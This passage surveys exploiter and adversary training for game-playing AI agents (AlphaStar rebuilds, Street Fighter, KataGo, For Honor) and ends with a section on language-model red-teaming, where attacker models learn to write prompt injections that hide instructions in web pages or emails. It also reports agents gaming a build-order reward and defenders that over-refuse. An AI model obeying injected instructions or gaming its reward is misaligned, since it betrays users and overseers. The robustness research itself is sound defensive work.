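Han and colleagues measured the leagues by relative population performance (RPP). They attribute the small gain for the whole league to the main agent's weakness early in training. The adaptive exploiters soon beat it more than half the time, find no model to inherit from and reset to their supervised networks, after which they behave much like AlphaStar's exploiters. If so, the main agents' gain over seven days probably came from the specialist starting networks and is weak evidence about the effect of inheritance. All four leagues had exploiters, so the experiment can't show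 how a league without them would have performed.

### TStarBot-X against people

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four human players. Two Master players lost 11–0 and 13–0, but both specialised in other races and played Zerg only for the test. A Grandmaster who normally plays Zerg lost 7–0 over two sessions, and another Grandmaster won one game out of five.

The player who won that game said the agent was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking", meaning that it struggled to do several things at once and to handle an opponent who did. Exploiters with the same network design would presumably share this weakness and so be unable to take advantage of it.

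### SCC and branching from the main agent

Like Han and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that training a useful exploiter from the supervised agent took longer as their league got stronger. Wang's group addressed this with *agent branching*, which starts the new exploiter from a copy of the current main agent.

A copy of the main agent wins half its games against the original, so training it into an exploiter requires some initial direction. Wang and colleagues found one in the strategy statistic $z$, which summarizes a human player's build order and units. The main agent's win rate against itself playing freely ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on which $z$ it was instructed to follow. An instruction that wins 65% of the time is already a rough exploit. A branched exploiter trains with such an instruction and is rewarded for following it as well as for winning, so it gets feedback throughout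 the game instead of only at the end.

In a Reaper rush, players raid an opponent's workers in the first minutes with Reapers, light Terran soldiers that can jump up and down cliffs. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty learning to do this well, but branched exploiters learned it. The main agent then learned to stop it, even when human players tried it. This fits the suggestion that AlphaStar's exploiters attempted cannon rushes but executed them too badly to teach the main agents a proper defence. Wang and colleagues give no win rates for the Reaper example.

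The exploiters took less computation to train, which left enough for three main agents. The first started from the supervised agent and trained for all 58 days. The second started from the same supervised agent about 15 days later and caught up with the first in about another 15 days. The third branched from the first and trained for about 15 days. The three agents played differently, which gave the league more variety.

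Wang and colleagues published no ablation of the league, so readers cannot tell how much of their result came from branching, the extra main agents or their improved neural network.

In test matches, SCC won 17 of 20 games:

| Opponent's MMR | Days SCC had trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 23 | 5–0 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 4–1 |
| 5,500 | 39 | 3–2 |
| 5,200 | 47 | 5–0 |

Wang and colleagues asked some of these players to use cheese and report that SCC dealt with it well. On 21 June 2020, SCC also beat two Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each in best-of-three matches. Four wins are a small sample, since an evenly matched agent would win four in a row about 6% of the time.

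Conditions also favoured SCC. It chose one of its main agents at random for each test game, so a player who found a flaw in one might face another in the next game. It had no explicit speed limit, and by the end it averaged about 400 actions per minute, with peaks below 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top human players, while Huang and colleagues say it was far above what people manage. TIME and TooDming were more impressed by its economy and constant raids than by its control of units.

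### Goal-conditioned exploiters in ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's arrangement of one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and changed what the exploiters try to do. AlphaStar's exploiters were free to pursue any strategy that won. Most of ROA-Star's have to win with a particular one, which the league chooses from the main agent's own record:

1. Before the league starts, the researchers group the build orders from 120,938 human games and pick 193 varied strategies, each described by a $z$.
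2. The main agent practises these strategies, one per game. For each, the league keeps a running average of the main agent's win rate and of its *execution deviation*, the edit distance between the build order it was told to follow and the one it produced.
3. When an exploiter resets, it has a 30% chance of becoming an *exploitative exploiter*, a 50% chance of becoming an *explorative exploiter* and a 20% chance of training without a goal, as in AlphaStar.
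4. An exploitative exploiter copies the current main agent and picks one of the 10% of strategies with the highest win rates.
5. An explorative exploiter returns to the supervised agent and picks one of the 15% of strategies that the main agent follows least accurately.
6. Both kinds keep their strategy until the next reset, so all their training goes into one plan.

The exploitative kind refines something the main agent already does well and mostly reveals weak unit control. The explorative kind looks for plans the main agent has neglected, which are a likely source of unfamiliar attacks.

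Explorative exploiters needed a different reward because agents learned to game AlphaStar's edit-distance reward. If the target is a Gateway, a Cybernetics Core, a Stargate and then Void Rays, warships that only a Stargate can produce, an agent can collect much of that reward by building the common items and skipping the Stargate, which makes the plan pointless. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only up to the first mistake. It also adds a term to the training loss that directly raises the probability of building the target item the agent missed.

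Huang and colleagues tried both rewards on six rare build orders for 400 million steps, the length of a main exploiter's training. They measured how often the agent built the last item in the build order after getting everything before it right. The rate was zero for all six build orders with AlphaStar's reward and between 50% and 80% with the new one.

This approach addresses one possible cause of AlphaStar's flaws, that some human strategies are too rare for an exploiter to learn by imitation. It does not extend the search beyond human play, because all 193 strategies came from replays and the exploiters were still penalised for drifting from the network they started from.

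### Opponent modelling and the scouting reward

Huang and colleagues also blamed AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes on poor scouting, and they gave every agent in the league a way to guess what the opponent was hiding.

They trained a separate network on human games. It receives only what a player can see of the enemy, condenses this into a short list of numbers, and uses the list to predict what the player can't see: how many of each unit the enemy has, which technologies it is researching, and whether it is putting key buildings outside its base. During league training this network stays fixed, and the agent receives the list as an extra input.

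The same predictions provide a reward for scouting. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward equal to the drop in the network's prediction error, measured by cross-entropy. Suppose the enemy has a hidden Stargate and the network gives this a probability of 20%. The error for that item is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. If a scout then finds signs of the Stargate and the probability rises to 80%, the error falls to 0.22, and the agent earns 1.39. The agent isn't penalized when the error rises, because prediction gets harder as a game goes on.

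Agents with this addition found new enemy buildings much sooner. Huang and colleagues also tested them against four opponents that had each trained on a single strategy:

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate of the AlphaStar copy | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templar from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport short distances | 22% | 52% |
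| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

Most of the gains are modest, but the copy's 22% against Stalkers is a real weakness, and the agent fixed it without any change to the exploiters.

### Whether the new exploiters found more weaknesses

To compare ROA-Star with AlphaStar, Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same amount of computation. They judged the exploiters mainly by playing all the models in each league against one another. The copy's exploiters gradually became less able to challenge its main agent, while ROA-Star's main agent always had evenly matched opponents among the exploiters.

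As in TStarBot-X, an even win rate against the main agent is weak evidence that an exploitative exploiter has found flaws, because the exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent and wins half its games before it has learned anything.

Even in ROA-Star, exploiters seem to have rarely reached the 70% win rate that gets them saved early, judging by the number of saved models. The main agent trained for about 44.2 billion steps. If the main exploiter trained at the same speed and always ran to its limit of 400 million steps, it would have been saved about 110 times, and the actual number was 113. If successful exploiters typically finished halfway to the limit, only about five of the 113 succeeded. The two league exploiters, which had to beat every player in the league, were saved 216 and 218 times, slightly fewer than the 221 expected if they always ran to their limit. As with AlphaStar, the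 main agent may have been robust, or the exploiters may have been undertrained.

The variety of the exploiters is a better argument for the new design. Huang and colleagues had each exploiter from the first ten days play 100 games against a common opponent and recorded which units and technologies it used. They scored each league's variety with the determinant of the table of similarities between its exploiters, which is close to zero when many of them play alike. The copy scored 0.002 and ROA-Star 0.229. ROA-Star's exploiters also used hidden buildings near the enemy, while the copy's did not.

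The main agents benefited too. After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested both against every model in both leagues:

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| League's relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The copy's main agent therefore had an exploitability of at least 0.98. The lower bound for ROA-Star is 0.12, and the models it faced included exploiters that had trained against its earlier versions. Some of the gap may reflect general strength, though, because a weaker agent can lose nearly every game to a stronger one that isn't exploiting any specific weakness.

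Huang and colleagues did shorter, five-day runs to measure the effect of each component, comparing each main agent's lowest win rate against the others. The published chart seems to show 6% for the copy, 12% with exploiters that follow random strategies, 21% with goal-conditioned exploiters, 19% with opponent modelling alone and 50% with everything combined. If so, opponent modelling helped about as much as goal-conditioned exploiters, and the two together helped far more than either. An agent may gain little from practising against many attacks if it can't tell which one is coming.

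The copy is not quite a fair stand-in for AlphaStar. ROA-Star's exploiters had a tenth of AlphaStar's step limits, and the copy presumably used the same short limits to fit its budget. Exploiters with ten times as long to train might have done better.

### Repeated games against professionals

Huang and colleagues pointed out that people learn an opponent's weaknesses over many games, and that a best-of-three or best-of-five match is too short for this. They invited three professional Protoss players, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world for that race, to play 20 games each against the final main agent. The agent averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, with a minimum of about 130 milliseconds between actions.

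This is much closer to a test of exploitability than AlphaStar's blind ladder games were. The players knew what they were facing, and the organisers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. They played sets of ten games a week apart and could watch replays during the breaks. Jieshi and MacSed also chose to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

ROA-Star drew 10–10 with each of Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It won at least three of its first five games against each player, but its win rate fell as they became familiar with it. It therefore won at most 7 of its last 15 games against each of Jieshi and MacSed.

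Huang and colleagues fairly conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat the agent continually, a notable result for a single frozen network. But the agent's results declined, and that trend matters more for exploitability than the final score. Twenty games are also too few to tell where the decline would have stopped. A player who wins 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

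ROA-Star also played herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, in two best-of-three matches. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. The results came in the same order as in the longer series, but with so few games this may be chance.

A video accompanying the paper shows AlphaStar losing to a cannon rush on the ladder, and ROA-Star scouting and stopping a cannon rush by a professional player. The authors picked the example, so it shows that ROA-Star can defend against the rush but not how often it does.

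### A robustness score with seven opponents

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded human games. It rates each agent's "robustness" against seven fixed opponents: one of the game's built-in bots and six agents trained on replays. The paper defines the score as one minus the agent's lowest win rate against any of these opponents, but the reported figures make sense only as the lowest win rate itself, since the strongest agents have the highest scores.

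AlphaStar's final agents score 100%. The best agent that learned only from replays scores 50%, and the version of AlphaStar's supervised agent closest to the league's starting agent scores 44%.

Mathieu and colleagues note that a Nash equilibrium would maximise the score if the panel contained every mixed strategy in the game. The panel has only seven opponents, all far weaker than the final AlphaStar and none trying to exploit the agent being tested, so a perfect score is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. The agents with perfect scores still lost to cannon rushes on the ladder.

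### Where the rebuilds agree and conflict

All three groups found that exploiters without a goal, which repeatedly reset to the supervised agent, use a lot of computation and often fail to catch up with the main agent. The findings are not fully independent, because Han's and Huang's teams share two authors. They also come from leagues that used a small fraction of AlphaStar's computation. But AlphaStar's own main exploiters also declined, so the problem probably doesn't disappear with scale.

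The groups disagree about where an exploiter should start:

- Wang and colleagues start from the main agent, which gives the exploiter all its skill but also its blind spots.
- Han and colleagues continue older exploiters or start from specialists.
- Huang and colleagues send at least half their exploiters back to the supervised agent, provided they have a specific strategy to learn.

Only Huang and colleagues tested the choice directly. In five-day runs, explorative exploiters, which start from the supervised agent, produced a stronger main agent than exploiters with random strategies did. Adding exploitative exploiters, which copy the main agent, strengthened it further. This suggests using both types, although the runs measured the main agent's rating rather than how exploitable it was.

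Han's and Huang's copies of AlphaStar's league also behaved differently. Han's collapsed into one of two early attacks, while Huang's favoured one route through the technology buildings and could defend to some extent. The difference may come from the race, since Zerg mirror matches are notorious for early aggression, or from Huang's larger budget for each agent.

The groups also disagree about how much strategic knowledge to build into training. Han and colleagues added it by hand, while Wang and colleagues emphasize that they did not. Their results against human players don't show which approach is better, because the opponents, races and speed limits all differed.

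None of the three groups trained a league without exploiters using the same amount of computation, so DeepMind's ablations remain the only direct evidence that a league does better with exploiters than without them. None of the groups froze its final main agent and trained a new opponent against it, either.

### Work since 2023

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a full-game agent against professionals since ROA-Star, or trained an opponent specifically to measure such an agent's exploitability. Some newer StarCraft II research has other aims. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, is about using language models to adjust an agent's policy during a game.

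Outsiders can now run the missing experiment without DeepMind's networks. Han and colleagues released TStarBot-X's code and trained parameters. OpenDILab has released DI-star, an open-source Zerg agent with trained networks that its developers describe as Grandmaster level. Their own rating is much weaker evidence of strength than AlphaStar's blind ladder test, but a public frozen agent is what an attacker needs, and people could play it as often as they liked.

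## Exploiter training outside StarCraft

Nobody appears to have frozen a finished StarCraft II main agent and trained a new opponent against it, but researchers have run this test on a league modelled on AlphaStar's in smaller games, and on a Go program stronger than any human player. Other researchers have tried to train exploiters with less compute, or have trained language models to attack one another.

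### A fresh opponent in Street Fighter

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, built a platform for training agents on fighting games. They compared five training methods on Street Fighter, with both sides playing the same character. One was a version of AlphaStar's league with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. The agents started from a network trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent and used no human games.

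Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. They did the same for the starting network.

| Method | Elo (left / right side) | New opponent's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play (FSP) | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
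| Two independent learners | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two independent learners, one learning faster | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Starting network | not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Built-in opponent | 1,395 / 1,541 | not tested |

On the left side, the league's agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 97% between them on this Elo scale. Yet new opponents beat the two agents almost equally often, and the difference of two percentage points is smaller than the variation between training runs. On the right side, the league's agent was rated 339 points higher but lost slightly more often to its new opponent. The league made agents stronger without making them measurably harder to exploit. A 94% win rate against these agents puts their exploitability at 0.88 or more.

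The main agent looked much harder to exploit when judged against opponents in its own league. In a payoff matrix from one stage of training, the left-side main agent beat every right-side player except the current main agent, including exploiters that had beaten its older copies. DeepMind's payoff matrix for AlphaStar showed much the same pattern, so it seems to be a poor guide to how an agent would fare against an opponent from outside the league.

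People could also beat the frozen agents fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and adding well-timed low kicks.

But these agents were not very strong. On the right side, the built-in opponent was rated higher than any of them, so some of the new opponents' wins probably came from better all-round play rather than from exploiting a specific flaw. The league also lacked the human data that gave AlphaStar's exploiters their variety. The experiment is good evidence that adding exploiters doesn't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence about a league of AlphaStar's size.

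Competitive Pokémon gives a similar result for agents that play far better. The benchmark *VGC-Bench* (2025) includes agents trained to handle sets of teams of four different sizes, and it tests the highest-rated agent for each size by training a new opponent against it. These opponents started from a network trained by imitation, as AlphaStar's exploiters did, and after 3 million steps each won nearly every game. The benchmark's best agent, trained by imitation and then fictitious play, won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games.

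### Training exploiters with the main agent's own estimates

Rebuilds of AlphaStar's league showed that exploiters with little training time often fail to catch up with the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to make exploiters learn faster. Most of the researchers worked at the game company Ubisoft, where a game can change daily during development, so a league that takes weeks to train is of little use.

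An ordinary main exploiter finds out only at the end of a game whether its plan worked. But the main agent it faces is frozen, and many such agents contain a function $Q$ that estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. In a zero-sum game, a bad position for the main agent is a good one for the exploiter. The minimax exploiter therefore receives this reward at each step:

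$$R_{\text{minimax}} = R - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a).$$

Here $R$ is the game's ordinary reward, $s'$ is the position the main agent faces next, and $\max_a Q(s', a)$ is its estimate of the value of its best action there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that estimate. The second term disappears when the game ends.

Suppose a win is worth 10, a loss −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the main agent's best action has an estimated value of 6, the exploiter receives about −0.06. If the exploiter forces the main agent into a position where the best action has an estimated value of −4, the exploiter receives about +0.04. An exploiter could collect such small positive rewards forever by prolonging the game, so Bairamian and colleagues shift the extra term to keep it at or below zero.

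The main agent's estimates come from games against other opponents, so they can be wrong about a new one, particularly in the main agent's blind spots. If a StarCraft agent did not recognise a cannon rush as dangerous, its estimates would stay high while the cannons went up, and the exploiter would get no encouragement to continue. The method may therefore favour positions that the main agent already knows to be bad. A small $\alpha$ limits this risk because the final result of the game still dominates.

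Bairamian and colleagues tested the method on four games:

- **Tic-Tac-Toe.** The opponent played perfectly, so its evaluation was exact. The minimax exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary one, and so did an agent that learned only from the opponent's evaluation.
- **Connect 4.** The opponent looked only three moves ahead. The minimax exploiter was again much faster, but the agent that relied on the evaluation alone collapsed to an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game.
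- **Atari Boxing.** The minimax exploiter beat an ordinary exploiter but learned more slowly than an agent with a reward for every punch it landed.
- ***For Honor*.** In this commercial sword-fighting game, Bairamian and colleagues trained a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter. After each success, the exploiter restarted from a random network.

In the *For Honor* league, an exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its games against the frozen main agent. The league with minimax exploiters produced 16 successful exploiters in about 100 hours, compared with 13 in the league with ordinary exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues also trained two leagues whose exploiters had hand-made rewards for landing hits or avoiding them. The main agent from the minimax league won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the ordinary league, and 66% and 70% against those from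 the other two.

Those duels compare the best run of each method and measure strength against three particular agents rather than exploitability. Every league had exploiters, so the duels don't show whether a main agent benefits from them.

The number of successful exploiters is a better indicator of exploitability. Each of the 16 won at least 85% of its games against a main agent, which puts that agent's exploitability at 0.7 or more. Before facing the next exploiter, the main agent had to win at least 85% of its games against every saved opponent. It kept fixing its weaknesses, but over 100 hours, new exploiters that started from random play could still find others.

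### Resetting exploiters in simulated football

Google Research Football is a simulator of eleven-a-side football. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used it to train agents that control a team's ten outfield players. Their league kept AlphaStar's main agent and main exploiter but dropped the league exploiter to save computation. They reset the exploiter at every generation and trained it only against the newest main agent, then added it to the pool of opponents.

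Unlike the *For Honor* exploiters, these restarted from skilled networks. Song and colleagues had first varied the rewards and opponents to train a set of policies with different styles, such as pressing opponents hard or passing often. At later stages, each generation of main agents and exploiters took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate. Exploiters kept beating the newest main agent, and the main agent kept learning to beat the new exploiter.

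Song and colleagues say little about which flaws the exploiters exposed. One exploiter they released passes well and has good general skills, so it may have won partly by playing better football. They also did not train a league without exploiters for comparison.

A clearer flaw appeared at an earlier stage, when agents training against the simulator's built-in team learned to move all their players into its half. This often caught the built-in team offside, and the agents then charged at the goal from the free kick. The tactic won most games against that team but left the agents with almost no defence.

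The built-in team also distorted a population that trained with PSRO. When Song and colleagues included it among the opponents, nearly every generation kept the charging style. Generation 16 kept some players back to defend and lost to the built-in team, but generation 17 gave up defending and beat it again. Song and colleagues then removed the built-in team from the pool. An exploiter with an unusual weakness could have the same effect on a league, because the main agent learns to take advantage of its opponents' mistakes as well as to defend against their attacks.

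### OpenAI Five without exploiters

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019 without having trained against dedicated exploiters. According to OpenAI, it played about 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against past versions.

OpenAI then let the public play against it online for several days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games, and 29 teams accounted for all 42 of its losses, so at least one team beat it more than once. The players knew they were facing the program and could try again, so these games tested for exploits better than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games. However, most of the players were far weaker than professionals, and the overall win rate would barely reflect a winning strategy that only a few teams had found. The program's record shows that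 exploiters aren't necessary for beating champions, but not how it would have done against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than human professionals. The adversary worked much like a main exploiter. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions, and learned only from its own moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs. This result is a problem for the hope, encouraged by Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, that strong strategies have few counters. AlphaStar's exploiters all started from human play, whereas the Go adversary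 started from a random network, partly to encourage exploration, and found a weakness that KataGo's long self-play had missed.

KataGo had not trained against exploiters, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) added them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In each of nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The final version beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds in most games. The researchers then trained a separate adversary, which started from an early copy of the original one and had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at a superhuman setting, with less than 5% of the computation spent on that KataGo, although it did worse when KataGo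 searched more deeply. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same basic idea, so KataGo had learned to stop particular versions without learning a general defence. The procedure used a single line of adversaries, each continuing from the last, whereas AlphaStar's league had several kinds of exploiter that often reset. A more varied league might have done better, but KataGo's success against the adversaries it trained with did not protect it from a new one.

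### Attackers and defenders in language models

Language models also need to resist opponents who look for weaknesses. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model working on someone else's task will follow them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to write such attacks. The paper does not cite AlphaStar, but the attacking model's role resembles a main exploiter's. It earns a reward when its attack succeeds, while the defending models earn theirs by resisting the attack and completing the original task.

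The defenders learn at the same time as the attacker, whereas AlphaStar's main agents met exploiters only as frozen copies. The attacker can also test draft attacks on a defender and revise them before submitting a final one.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, encouraged it to look for each defender's weakness. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and found that attacks that worked on one often failed on others. GPT-Red is rewarded for beating one chosen defender at a time, so it can specialise in a way that AlphaStar's 70% rule discouraged.

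Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker alone. It became better against the defender it trained with but worse against other defenders, and its attacks became more repetitive. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found that an attacker trained alone converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. When one model learned to play both attacker and defender, its attacks were more varied. A narrow attacker is enough to show that one frozen model is exploitable, but it is a poor training partner for a model that has to resist many kinds of attack.

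Defenders can also become too cautious. A language model could resist every attack by refusing every request, much as a StarCraft agent could guard against rushes so heavily that its economy suffers. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training an attacker and a defender in turns, with one frozen while the other learns. The defender also earns a reward for answering harmless requests helpfully, so refusing everything is no longer a good strategy.

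OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its own tests show a large improvement:

- **Stronger attacks and new settings.** GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on datasets and a whole area of use, agentic coding, that it had kept out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.
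- **New attacks by GPT-Red.** In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 before submitting them. Fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded.
- **Attacks by people.** GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks in a dataset that human competitors had written in 2025.

The human attackers had not practised against GPT-5.6, so their failure is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. GPT-Red's low success rate is stronger evidence, because it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6. However, GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, KataGo also beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a newly trained adversary could still exploit it easily.
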